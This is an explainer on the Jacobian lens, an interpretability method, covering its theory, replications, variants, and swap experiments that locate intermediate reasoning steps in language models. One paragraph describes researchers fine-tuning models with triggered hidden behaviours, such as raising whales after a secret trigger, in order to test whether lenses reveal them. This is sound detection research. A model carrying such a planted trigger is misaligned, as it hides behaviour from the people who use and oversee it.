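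‖J_ℓ v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The magnitude a(v) is the average size of the effect on the final states. Lag coherence, ρ_τ, is close to 1 if the effect points the same way at every later token and close to 0 if it keeps changing direction. Context coherence, ρ_c, similarly measures how consistent the effect's direction is across texts.

Suppose that moving the state along one direction always raises a word's score by 2. Moving it along another direction raises the score by 6 in 55% of texts and lowers it by 6 in the other 45%, so the average effect is 6 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.6. The J-lens responds more than three times as strongly to the weaker but consistent direction.

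The lens should therefore be good at finding information such as a document's topic, which stays relevant for many tokens and has a similar effect in many texts, but worse at finding grammatical information, which changes from word to word. Ostrow and colleagues use this to explain why the J-lens shows a concept that Claude maintains while copying an unrelated sentence, since the concept stays the same throughout. The same bias might contribute to the missing "adjective" label in the earlier example, although nobody has tested that.

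This preference also affects the words in a readout, because each token's J-lens vector is a weighted mixture of the directions that survive averaging. A direction's weight depends on its strength and on how well its effect on the final state matches the token's unembedding row. Neither the directions nor their weights depend on how much hidden states vary along them, so the lens can pick out directions that account for very little of the variance.

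To test the theory, Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to predict sequences generated by three hidden variables. In one experiment, the variables kept their values from one step to the next with probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. The J-lens gave the most weight to the most persistent variable, as the theory predicted. In another experiment, the variables moved around a ring of eight states at different speeds, so the faster ones' effects changed direction from token to token. The lens ranked the slower variables higher in every trained model at the first layer and in all but one at the second.

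Ostrow and colleagues also propose a family of lenses for content that changes quickly. Each lens multiplies the Jacobian for the token τ positions ahead by e^(−iωτ), instead of taking a plain average over later tokens, to pick out effects that oscillate at a chosen frequency ω. In the small transformers, changing ω brought out variables that change at different speeds. These lenses might bring out grammar in a language model, but they were tested only on toy models. The formula also leaves out the effect at the same position, which contributed a lot to the readouts in Qwen3-8B.

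### Replications on open models

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, to write the public review of its paper. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, Nanda also built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 prompts, as *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports. They had to create new test questions that the smaller model could answer, and the results were uneven:

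| Prompt set | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Multilingual | Replicated for both readouts and swaps |
| Typos | Replicated |
| Associations | Low scores, but relevant words ranked well above others on inspection |
| Multi-step facts | Weak effect, and swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate |
| Poetry | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

The result for multi-step facts casts doubt on the causal claim. If the directions for "France" and "Paris" overlap, swapping "France" for another country could change the answer directly, without the model using the country as an intermediate step. Nanda thinks the questions were too easy and contained too many pairs like this. The two failures could come from mistakes in the replication or from the weaker model.

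The review concludes that the core claims replicated, based partly on experiments beyond the six prompt sets. These include a weak but positive effect when the researchers swapped the item the model was about to name. The six prompt sets alone produced two clear successes, two failures and two results that are open to interpretation.

*The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online tutorial, reran Anthropic's prompts with the same type of score, taking each word's best rank over 23 layers.

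| Prompt set | J-lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Multi-step facts | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Multilingual | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Associations | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Poetry | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The J-lens scored higher on all six sets, but only four of the differences mean much, because both lenses scored close to zero on associations and poetry. The poetry test also failed on Qwen 3.6 27B. Planning a rhyme several words ahead may require a more capable model, so weaker models may contain little for any lens to find.

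J-lens vectors can also steer small models. Makwana (2026), in *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, combined the vectors of a few related words and added the result to the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B. The method worked well for simple behaviours such as writing in capital letters. For behaviours that a few words can't describe, it was brittle and the model tended to hallucinate. Makwana used a ready-made lens from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the inside of language models. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* also lets visitors view the readouts for Qwen in a browser.

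### The failure on GPT-2

The replication attempt on GPT-2 tested something different from the studies above. In it, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all but one of 34 layers. The code appears to have been correct, since it reproduced the logit lens exactly when the identity matrix replaced J_ℓ, and its derivatives matched the effects of actual small changes to the network.

The main test measured the median rank of the model's own top next token in each lens over 60 prompts. In GPT-2 small, the rank stayed between 1 and 43 in the logit lens. In the J-lens, it was in the thousands at early layers and reached about 5 to 38 only in the last two layers. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that the J-lens is the worst of the three lenses at next-token prediction, so it does not contradict the claim that the J-lens is better at showing intermediates.

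In another test, which is harder to dismiss, the J-lens predicted later tokens worse than the logit lens, even though it averages over effects on those tokens and might be expected to predict them better. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the gap was 8 to 9 nats for each of the next five tokens. In GPT-2 medium, it grew from 5.0 nats for the nearest token to 7.3 for the fifth.

Even so, a lens that shows what a state could make the model output in many contexts doesn't have to predict which token will come third in this one, which is often a comma or a word like "the". Neither test checked for unspoken intermediates, so the main claim about the J-lens remains untested on GPT-2. The results do show that the logit lens is better than the J-lens for forecasting the output of a small GPT-2.

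The study also found that a few positions at the start of each text can strongly influence the average. Skipping the first 16 tokens improved the J-lens's typical rank at early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and skipping the first 32 improved it to 408. Using five times as many sequences made almost no difference. Neither change made the J-lens outperform the logit lens at any layer.

### How common words inflate rank scores

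A lens with a constant readout can score well on rank, as it can on perplexity. If it always returns the vocabulary in order of frequency, it ranks the next token near the top whenever that token is "the" or a comma, and this happens often enough to give it a good median rank.

The GPT-2 study found that one source of this problem is a fixed vector added by the model's final normalization, which raises or lowers each token's score by a constant amount in both lenses. Over a sample of 300,000 tokens, this constant had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of a token's frequency. When it was removed, the median rank of the correct token at layer 0 worsened from 43 to 910 in the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 in the J-lens. A random ordering of the vocabulary would give about 25,000, so the J-lens did worse than chance. The logit lens still did better than the J-lens at every layer,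 but most of its apparent accuracy at layer 0 had come from the constant.

An attempt to simplify the J-lens went wrong for a similar reason. Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in each matrix made the J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts, and all of them were generic filler. Most of the remaining entries came from two of GPT-2's unusually large coordinates. The simplified lens was just listing common tokens, which raised its score.

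Counting the distinct top tokens is a quick way to detect this. Researchers can also compare a lens with a fixed list sorted by frequency, or apply the shuffling test suggested earlier for the tuned lens. Anthropic's comparison is probably less vulnerable, because its intermediates are content words such as "Mars" rather than punctuation. A lens that favours common content words could still have some advantage in that comparison.

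### Attempts to clean up the average

Most proposed improvements keep the J-lens's single matrix per layer and try to remove noise from it. Yan and colleagues measured how strongly each pair of positions is linked by the squared size of the pair's Jacobian. A small share of pairs accounted for most of the total strength. The strongest links mainly connected a position to itself or a close neighbour, or involved a few positions that influence or are influenced by many others. Building the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs raised the average count of visible intermediates in Qwen3-8B from 18.7 to 22.1. With only the strongest 1%, the count fell to 16.5, so some of the weaker links carry useful information.

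*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* changes how the derivatives are calculated. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a network's output back to its inputs and replaces some exact derivatives with simpler rules. This limits the errors that build up going back through many layers. The R-lens gave clearer readouts in early layers, with fewer irrelevant words, and found some concepts that the J-lens missed. However, it lacks the J-lens's simple interpretation, because its matrix is no longer the average effect of a small change. This makes interventions even more important for checking its results.

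Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, combine this backward pass with a more selective average in the J++ lens. They group similar hidden states at each layer into clusters, compute a separate average Jacobian for each cluster and add these up with learned weights:

J++_ℓ = w_1 J_ℓ,1 + w_2 J_ℓ,2 + … + w_n J_ℓ,n

The weights mainly discard clusters with poor readouts. A final filter removes tokens that appear for no good reason. In the reported tests, the J++ lens showed intermediates more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens.

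Training the weights brings back a little of the tuned lens's risk, because the J++ lens learns to show the kind of word its makers are looking for. Petrowitsch and colleagues' training tasks include questions such as how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, where the lens should show the unspoken word "heart". But their version for Qwen3.5-4B has only eight trained weights per layer, one for each cluster, compared with millions for a tuned lens, so it has very little room to memorize answers.

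By late November 2026, there were enough variants that *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) drew a family tree of them. Independent comparisons are rarer, but Petrowitsch and colleagues provide one on a task that the J++ lens was not trained for. They fine-tuned models to have hidden behaviours, such as bringing up whales after a secret trigger, and used each lens to decode the difference between the original and fine-tuned weights. In 10 of 12 settings, the J-lens gave the words that revealed the behaviour a better median rank across layers than the logit lens did. But it also raised the same unrelated words at many layers, so the list combined over all layers rarely improved. The J++ lens improved the combined list in all 12 settings. When they decoded differences between hidden states instead of weights, both lenses improved the readouts for some behaviours and made them worse for others.

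## Intermediate reasoning steps found in the middle layers

When a language model answers a question that takes two steps, its middle layers often contain the result of the first step, even when the word for it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues found such words with the Jacobian lens and swapped them for others. The model's answer often changed to match, which is good evidence that the model was using the original words. The swaps worked best on countries and worst on number words.

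### A spider, a sum and a rhyme

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" does not name the animal, but the J-lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers, and the model answers "8". When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction at every token position, the top answer became "6". The edit did not involve legs or numbers, so the later layers seem to derive the number of legs from whichever animal is represented in the intermediate layers.

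When Neuronpedia tried the spider question on the open model Qwen, the top entry in the lens was "spiders". It also found that swaps on smaller models are easy to overdo and that editing fewer layers helped.

Arithmetic allows a stricter test because the steps have a fixed order. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, by way of 21 and 42. None of the three numbers appears in the first third of the network. They then rise in the ranking together until around 71% depth, where 21 reaches first place. The number 42 reaches first place at around 79% depth, and 49 only in the final layers.

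To check that this order reflects the calculation, Gurnee and colleagues edited the hidden state without using the lens. They averaged the states from many prompts in which the first step gives some other number v, and did the same for prompts in which it gives 21. They then added the difference at a single layer:

h′ = h + (average state when the step gives v) − (average state when it gives 21)

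This edit changed the answer at around 71% depth but not at earlier or later layers. The same edit worked for 42 at around 79% and for 49 only in the last few layers, so both methods found the same order at the same depths. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* cautions that the study sampled only some of the layers, so the steps may overlap more than they appear to.

Swaps on Claude Sonnet 4.5 also show how the model uses each number. The lens also showed the word "doubled", as if the model had combined "times" and "2" into one operation.

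| Swap | Calculation it implies | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 becomes the top answer |
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 becomes the top answer |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 becomes the top answer |
| 7 for another number | 42 plus that number | The implied answer gains, but 49 stays first |
| 4 or 17 for another number | A different first sum | Almost none |

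The third example involves planning. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continues "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens shows "fight" before the model has written any of the second line. Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, so the planned ending must have influenced the words leading up to it.

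An intermediate step can also be a decision. In another prompt, the model reads that its last choice, A, made it either happy or sad, and must then choose between A and B. At the final full stop, the lens shows words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. The prompt names both options, so the lens is showing which one the model has selected. Exchanging "repeat" and "switch" reversed the choice in both versions.

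### Fifty two-step questions

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the spider experiment on 50 factual questions with a known first step. They picked each replacement at random from the same category, such as another animal, and counted a swap as successful only if the matching answer became the model's top prediction. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models tested, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

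A 70% success rate is possible whether the lens found the direction that matters or only something near it. To distinguish these cases, Gurnee and colleagues took 90 two-step questions and built a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens. They averaged the hidden states from prompts that imply the same concept in different ways, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split each direction into a J-space component, which a combination of 25 J-lens vectors can reproduce, and a remainder.

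Swapping the J-space component changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, although that component accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the direction's variance. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space component at its original value. On these questions, most of the effect therefore came from the small part of the state that the lens can map to words.

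### Do the swaps just insert the answer?

The spider result could simply be due to overlapping directions, like the result for "France" and "Paris" on Qwen 3.6 27B. The direction for "spider" might already contain some of the direction for "8", and the direction for "ant" some of the direction for "6".

Suppose all four directions have length 1, "spider" overlaps with "8" by 0.2 and "ant" with "6" by 0.2, and every other pair is at right angles. A state with 10 units of "spider" then has 2 units along "8". Replacing "spider" with "ant" moves those 2 units to "6", and so does swapping "8" for "6" directly. If overlap were the whole explanation, both swaps should start working at the same depth.

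Gurnee and colleagues applied both kinds of swap at different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5. The intermediate swaps took effect a median of about 17% earlier than the answer swaps, so the model was evidently using the first step before it had computed the second.

In a subtler version discussed in the review, "France" and "Paris" share a general direction for Frenchness. The model would compute in parallel that the answer is French and that it is a capital, then add the two together. This version also predicts that the two swaps should be about equally effective at the same layers, so the review counts the timing as evidence against it.

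The control measures the typical case among successful trials, so swaps on some questions could still succeed because of overlap. It also applies only to the model tested. On Qwen 3.6 27B, where answer swaps always beat intermediate swaps, overlap remains a reasonable explanation.

The arithmetic swaps are stronger evidence. In the same prompt, inserting 63 produced 70 when it replaced 42 and 133 when it replaced 21. A fixed overlap between 63 and some answer would have favoured the same answer both times. The evidence from the couplet is less clear, because "morning" and "light" often occur together and the timing control covered only the two-step questions.

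### One swap across sixteen questions

If "France" is a general-purpose representation, replacing it should change the answer to any question about France. Gurnee and colleagues replaced it with the representation of "China" on prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model gave China's each time. They then ran the same test on four categories, each with four questions and twelve word pairs, for 192 trials in total.

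| Category | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals | 34 of 96 |
| Number words | 0 of 48 |
| Total | 76 of 192 |

Swapping months worked more often than swapping animals, which rarely worked. In most failures, the model kept its original answer, and the intended answer often moved up the ranking without reaching the top. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the number of successes to 101, so many of the failed edits were in the right direction but too weak.

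Swaps failed mostly where the original word was only weakly present in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues measured this presence as the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the word's J-lens vector, which was highest for countries and lowest for number words. The model might process small numbers without using the J-lens directions, or represent them in directions that the J-lens vectors for number words do not match.

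In the arithmetic example, swapping 21 and 42, which the model had computed, changed the answer, but swapping 4 and 17, which it had read in the prompt, did almost nothing. Number words in the sixteen-question test also came from the prompt. Perhaps the model only converts a number into a form the lens can read once it has calculated with it, although the partial effect of swapping 7 doesn't fit this explanation neatly.

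Words with several meanings cause similar trouble. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) tested J-lens swaps on Gemma 3 4B, Google's 34-layer open model. At the best layer, the swaps worked for 73% of pairs when the task was to name a country's capital, but for at most 1% when it was to give an antonym or translate from English to French. Copying in the new word's entire hidden state worked for at least 80% of pairs in each of these tasks, so the hidden state did contain the necessary information.

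The J-lens did not rank antonym and translation words highly at their own positions. Words with more dictionary senses, such as "flat", ranked worse in early layers. Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to the averaging in the J-lens, which keeps only the effects a word has in every context. A name has about the same effect everywhere, but the effect of "flat" varies until the context has settled its meaning. By the layers where the lens could read such words, the model had usually already copied the relevant information to later tokens.

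### Two places to read "Texas"

Researchers used lens readouts to study two-step recall before the J-lens existed. As Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks recount in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), Yang and colleagues found in 2024 that models internally identify the singer when asked for the mother of the singer of "Superstition". The evidence that the models then used the singer to find the mother was weaker. In the same year, Biran and colleagues traced the first step to early layers and the second to later ones. Copying a late hidden state back into an earlier layer gave the model more layers to finish in and corrected up to 66% of its wrong answers.

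Zahedi and colleagues used both readouts and swaps to study questions such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", where the first step is "Texas" and the answer is "Austin". Gemma correctly answered 25 of the 46 questions about US cities and 30 of the 51 about cities elsewhere. For the US questions, the J-lens typically ranked the state among its top five words at the city's token from layer 7, while the logit lens did so only from layer 22.

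Both lenses also show the state at the last token of the prompt, shortly before the capital appears there. The swaps gave very different results at the two positions. The table shows how often the model produced the capital of the new state or country when the inserted direction was four times as strong as the one removed.

| Edit | US cities | Other cities |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the state or country at the city token, J-lens directions | 92% | 98% |
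| The same swap with logit lens directions | 38% | 25% |
| Swap the city itself | 65% | 85% |
| Swap the state or country at the last token | At most 8% | At most 22% |

Copying whole states from a prompt about another city showed when the information moves. Replacing the state at the city token changed the answer only up to layer 24, and replacing the state at the last token changed it only from layer 25. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that Gemma works out the capital from the "Texas" at the city token, while the "Texas" at the last token is readable but unused.

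Swapping "Texas" for "California" at the last token may be too strong an edit. It made the model say "California", so it could have pushed that word straight into the output and hidden any effect on the second step. A weaker swap might distinguish the direct effect on the output from an effect on the second step.

Overlap may also be a problem for the questions about cities outside the US. At the last token, the capital appeared no later than the country in 77% of cases, which suggests the model had memorized a direct link from city to capital. But swapping the country still changed the answer 98% of the time. Either the model uses the country after all, or the directions for countries and their capitals overlap. Swapping the capitals at the city token, as Gurnee and colleagues did for Claude, would help distinguish between these explanations.

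### English words and Latin letters

Some intermediate words are in a different language from both the question and the answer. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), Claude answered 大 ("big"), but the middle-layer readouts contained the English words "big" and "bigger". Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to 长 ("long"). The readouts also contained the word "Chinese", as though the model were storing the concept and the output language separately.

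Gurgurov and colleagues trace the idea to Wendler and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that models process other languages through English-like representations in their intermediate layers. The intermediate language is not always English. In 2025, Zhong and colleagues found that Japanese models alternate between English and Japanese depending on the target language. When Brauer and colleagues searched for intermediate steps in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large Chinese models, they had to accept either English or Chinese words.

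An English readout doesn't prove that the model is using English. According to the review, a word and its translation probably have similar directions that differ mainly by language. If the English token's row in the unembedding matrix has a slightly larger norm, English will rank first even when the hidden state contains a language-neutral concept. The Chinese swap has the same weakness, because an edit to "big" would also change much of what "big" and 大 have in common.

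The Latin-letter pieces of the Hindi-script word for "tiger" in Llama-2-13B are part of a general pattern. Gurgurov and colleagues had several models convert Malayalam words into Arabic, Telugu, Devanagari, Cyrillic and Greek script, and counted how often a Latin-letter piece ranked first in the logit lens with a probability above 10%. Such pieces appeared in the upper layers for all five scripts, and more often than in earlier results for translation or repetition.

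They also found that models represent script separately from much of the meaning. For each layer, they took the difference between the average hidden states of the same sentences in native and Latin script. Adding this difference at every layer switched the script of the output while mostly preserving its meaning. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying the outputs of five attention heads from a native-script run was enough to turn Latin output into Devanagari in every test, as long as the copying continued throughout generation. No similarly small group of heads could turn Devanagari output into Latin.

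These interventions show how a model selects a script, but they don't show that it has to spell a word in Latin letters first. Removing the Latin-letter pieces from the middle layers and checking whether the conversion still works would test this more directly.

### Steps the model never writes down

Models can also carry out intermediate steps at meaningless filler tokens. Brauer and colleagues placed rows of dots or counting sequences between a question and its answer. With 50 counting tokens, Kimi K2's accuracy at adding two numbers it had to recall, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, rose from 27% to 36%. Filler tokens raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on chains of small equations from 31% to 61%.

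In DeepSeek V3, the logit lens decoded the first fact at the early dots, the second at later ones, and their sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both facts were readable and the sum was not, so the model had retrieved the numbers but failed to add them. A Jacobian lens found all three values at the same layers and positions, with nearly the same accuracy.

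To test whether the model used these values, Brauer and colleagues copied the information that attention reads from the dots in one question into another that differed in one fact. The answer belonging to the first question rose from rank 88 to rank 18. Copying only the 12 positions where the lens most often showed that fact produced 93% of the improvement, while the other 41 positions had little effect. Complete changes of answer were much less common, occurring 13% of the time in a simpler task with one fact and 100 dots.

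Answers can be readable early even when the model writes out its reasoning. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma 3 4B to think step by step and looked for its final answer at positions in the text before the first word of reasoning. The table gives the share of correctly answered questions for which the answer ranked first at one or more of those positions.

| Type of question | Logit lens | J-lens |
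|---|---|---|
| One fact | 89% | 92% |
| Two facts | 39% | 43% |
| Deduction and tracking of objects | 53% | 63% |
| Putting objects in order | 7% | 5% |

Plausible wrong answers ranked first in at most 5% of cases for the first three types, so the lenses were not just returning any suitable word. For the ordering puzzles, wrong answers ranked higher than right ones, which suggests the model needed its written steps. The study did not edit the early answers, so it does not show whether the model relied on them for the other types.

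### Models trained to reason in vectors

Some developers train models to replace written reasoning with a series of hidden vectors, a technique called latent chain-of-thought. A lens is then one of the few ways to follow the steps. Liang and Pan (2026) studied CODI, a method that trains a model to match the hidden state it would have reached by writing out its reasoning, in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* Their main model had only three layers and produced six latent vectors before each answer.

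The task was a chain of calculations in which every result depends on the one before:

s_1 = x_1, and then s_t = (s_(t−1) × x_t + 1) mod 50

"Mod 50" means the remainder after division by 50. With the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the intermediate result is 55 mod 50 = 5, and the answer is 5 × 4 + 1 = 21.

On these two-step problems, the logit lens gave the intermediate result an average probability of 36 to 71% across the six latent vectors. Liang and Pan changed the second input and then restored the original hidden state at one position at a time. This recovered up to 100% of the correct answers at the marker before the latent vectors, about 80% at the first vector and about 70% at the second. It recovered none at the later vectors, even though the intermediate result was still readable there.

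With three steps, both intermediate results appeared. With four or more, only the last one or two did. Liang and Pan attribute this to how much earlier information the model can discard without changing the answer. For example, multiplying by 10 modulo 50 gives a result that depends only on the previous number's remainder after division by 5, so most of the earlier history no longer matters. When they replaced the modulus 50 with a prime number, every multiplication except by zero preserved the full history. Accuracy dropped, and the intermediate results became hard or impossible to read.

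The logit lens works better on some looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained small looped transformers to follow chains of relations between entities, with only the final answer as feedback. In one design, the lens at the answer position showed the correct current entity after every loop, even on chains longer than any in training. When the researchers replaced the hidden state at that position with one from another example, the model applied its next relation to the entity from that example.

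These models suit the logit lens unusually well because they were trained with different numbers of loops, so the output step had to work on states from many stages of the computation. Even here, Liang and colleagues found correct answers without the expected intermediate entities, because the models could exploit shortcuts in some tasks.

A lens may also find nothing because a latent vector contains little information. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) applied the J-lens to a chess model with four latent "thoughts" and got mostly incoherent words that were much the same for every board. Comparing the vectors without a lens also revealed little information specific to the board. Replacing the thoughts barely changed how often the model made a legal move, so the model did not need them for that.

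## Processing that no vocabulary lens shows

The Jacobian lens shows more of the middle layers than the logit lens does, but much of what a model computes never appears as a word. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, its readouts are close to random for about the first third of the network. Deeper in, where the lens works, its word directions account for at most a tenth of the variation in the hidden state. Some of the remaining variation matters for ordinary behaviour, such as continuing a passage in the right language or ending a line at the right width.

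### Readouts in the first third of Sonnet 4.5

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues measured how far J-lens readouts differ from noise. In a random readout, the scores of the vocabulary tokens roughly follow a bell curve. In a meaningful one, a few tokens score far above the rest. Excess kurtosis measures the difference:

κ = average of ((s − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ − 3

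The excess kurtosis κ of the token scores s is 0 for a bell curve. If 10 tokens out of 50,000 score 20 standard deviations above the others, κ is about 27. In Sonnet 4.5, κ stays near zero through the first third of the layers, then rises, and falls again in the last few.

The J-lens vectors are also concentrated in a small part of the space in these early layers. Suppose a hidden state has 5,000 numbers and all the J-lens vectors lie in a 50-dimensional subspace. The readout then depends on only 50 numbers computed from the state, and anything in the other 4,950 dimensions can change without affecting it. These layers also form the early block in the comparison of token directions above, and their top word reappears at nearby positions hardly more often than chance.

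All of these measurements use the lens, so they can't answer the question that Gurnee and colleagues leave open. The early layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words, or the lens may fail there because so many layers separate them from the output. The small subspace fits both explanations, since averaging the Jacobians could also have removed directions that the model relies on.

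### When the model settles on one country

The earlier experiment with blended country names avoids this problem because its main measurement does not use the lens. Each blend of countries A and B has the embedding

e = (1 − α) e_B + α e_A

Gurnee and colleagues used 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences each and varied α from 0 to 1. If h_A and h_B are the hidden states for the unmixed names at some layer, the position of the blended state h on the line between them is

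share = (h − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖².

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In early layers it changes smoothly with α, but from about 38% depth onward it jumps from near 0 to near 1 at a threshold.

The researchers also checked that individual runs settle on one country. For each pair, they chose the value of α that was most ambiguous on average. In early layers, the shares clustered around 0.5. About halfway through the network, the shares for the part of the state along the J-lens directions were mostly near 0 or 1, while those for the rest were often still in between. Somewhat deeper, both had settled.

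The change is gradual and starts before 38% depth. The range of α over which the share climbs from 10% to 90% narrows steeply between about 21% and 42% depth, so the model starts to settle on a country well inside the unread range. After the first few layers, still in the unread range, the lens begins to rank an unmixed country's name highly at that name's own position, although this may be little more than the input token. For the most ambiguous mixtures, it shows a name only from about 38% depth.

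Earlier layers may still contain nameable content even if a change occurs near the depth where the lens starts to work, since a model could represent two possible countries before choosing between them. Blended embeddings also never occur in ordinary text, so the sharp choice may partly reflect how the network handles unfamiliar inputs.

### Early words that the J-lens misses

Results from open models suggest that the lens causes at least part of the gap. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* compared the J-lens with the R-lens, the variant that replaces some exact derivatives with simpler rules.

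| Token being read | Related word | R-lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sushi" | Japan | Appears at layer 2 | Appears at layer 14 |
| "Jordan", after "Michael" | basketball | Appears at layer 4 | Appears at layer 20 |
| "aganst" | against | Ranks first at layer 4 | Never appears at this position |
| "Verona" | Italy | Ranks first around layer 5 | Ranks below 1,000 |

The post concludes that the early layers clearly contain something for a lens to show. To test whether the models use it, the researchers removed the direction for the intermediate word from the first half of the layers on 30 two-step questions. On most models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit lens direction. The exceptions were the two smaller mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLPs. The R-lens also had no advantage in readouts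 on the smallest model of either type.

An early "Japan" may come from the embedding of "sushi" rather than from a step in answering where sushi originated. If the embedding already has a component associated with Japan, the R-lens would pick it up in any text. Applying the lens to "sushi" in a recipe would help to check this. If "Japan" ranks just as high there, the readout reflects the word's usual associations rather than the question.

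The researchers also estimated how early in the model to expect a lens to work. They trained probes to tell ten concepts in a category apart, such as ten famous athletes, and found the first layer at which the probes were at least 99% accurate. The R-lens consistently showed concepts earlier than the J-lens and came closer to this layer. For landmarks, it succeeded at an earlier layer than the probes did, so the estimate is only a rough guide.

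The improvement does not extend to every use. *U-Space* (2026), a study of when and why language models become uncertain, found no benefit from the R-lens in early layers on its task. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out that the R-lens can change which directions stand out but adds no new vocabulary, so it still cannot show concepts that have no token.

### Putting words back together

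Early layers assemble words from their fragments, a process called detokenization. "Table" may reach a model as one token or as "ta" and "ble", and later layers need the same concept in both cases. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) located whole-word representations at the last fragment of a word, in early to middle layers. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found signs of the process in a model's weights, without running the model.

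In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) identified which parts of the network assemble word fragments into whole words. They took English words that Llama-2-7B normally reads as one token and split them into fragments. Near the end of the network, they measured the cosine similarity between the state at the last fragment and the state for the intact word. A high value means the model has reconstructed the word.

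The model's predictions depend on where a word is split. Splitting "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced" led to almost the same next-word predictions as the intact word, including "technology". When it was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of a new word. Among the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, the model's top prediction matched the one for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% among the lowest fifth.

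To separate the roles of attention and the MLP, Busigin and Pinter paired successful splits with failed ones that ended in the same fragment. For example, "po" plus "or" gives "poor", but "err" plus "or" fails to give "error". Because the last fragment is the same, any difference at that position must come from what attention brings in from the first fragment. Copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer) from the "poor" run into the "error" run moved the final state towards "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap between the failed and successful runs.

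Other pairs shared the first fragment, as in "fo" plus "lder" and "fo" plus "od". For these pairs, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP output of the same layer closed 53%. Attention therefore supplies information about the earlier fragment, and the MLP combines it with the current one.

A lens would probably not show this exchange. The three attention heads that contribute the most write vectors whose average cosine similarity to the intact word's embedding is only 0.053. These vectors help the MLP construct the word but don't yet represent it. Scaling the MLP's output up from zero improved the reconstruction smoothly, which suggests the MLP gradually transforms its input rather than looking up a finished word.

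Words split into more fragments take a few more layers. Llama-2-7B had closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for words in two fragments and by layer 6, or 19% of its depth, for words in six. In all twelve models tested, attention and the MLP had the same roles, and most of the processing happened in the first 6 to 30% of layers. Models with rotary position encoding, which lets attention use the distance between tokens directly, needed one to five layers, while those that learn a separate vector for each absolute position needed five to ten.

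Detokenization can therefore explain some of the range that lenses cannot read, but probably not all of it. In the models that detokenize fastest, the process finishes well before a third of the way through the layers, and a lens could in principle show the finished word. The timing may differ for rare words and names. Busigin and Pinter could not test these because their method needs a single-token version of each word for comparison.

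They also found that a single direction at layer 2 of Llama-2-7B predicted whether the reconstruction would succeed. A vocabulary lens has no obvious token for this signal. They fitted the direction separately for isolated words and for words in Wikipedia sentences. Given one successful and one failed split, the direction ranked the successful one higher 94% of the time for isolated words and 97% of the time for words in sentences.

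### A small share of variance with a large effect

In the layers where the J-lens works, a hidden state typically has about 25 active J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues found that these vectors never explain more than 10% of the variance, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain. At least 90% of the variance therefore lies outside the J-space component.

This doesn't mean that the lens misses 90% of what matters. The researchers repeated the experiment that turned "Soccer" into "Rugby", but built a vector for each concept from the model's states when it was asked to talk about that concept. As with the two-step questions, they split each vector into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component typically accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance. They used each part to swap the chosen item for another, scaling all the edits to the same size.

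| What they swapped | New item among the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

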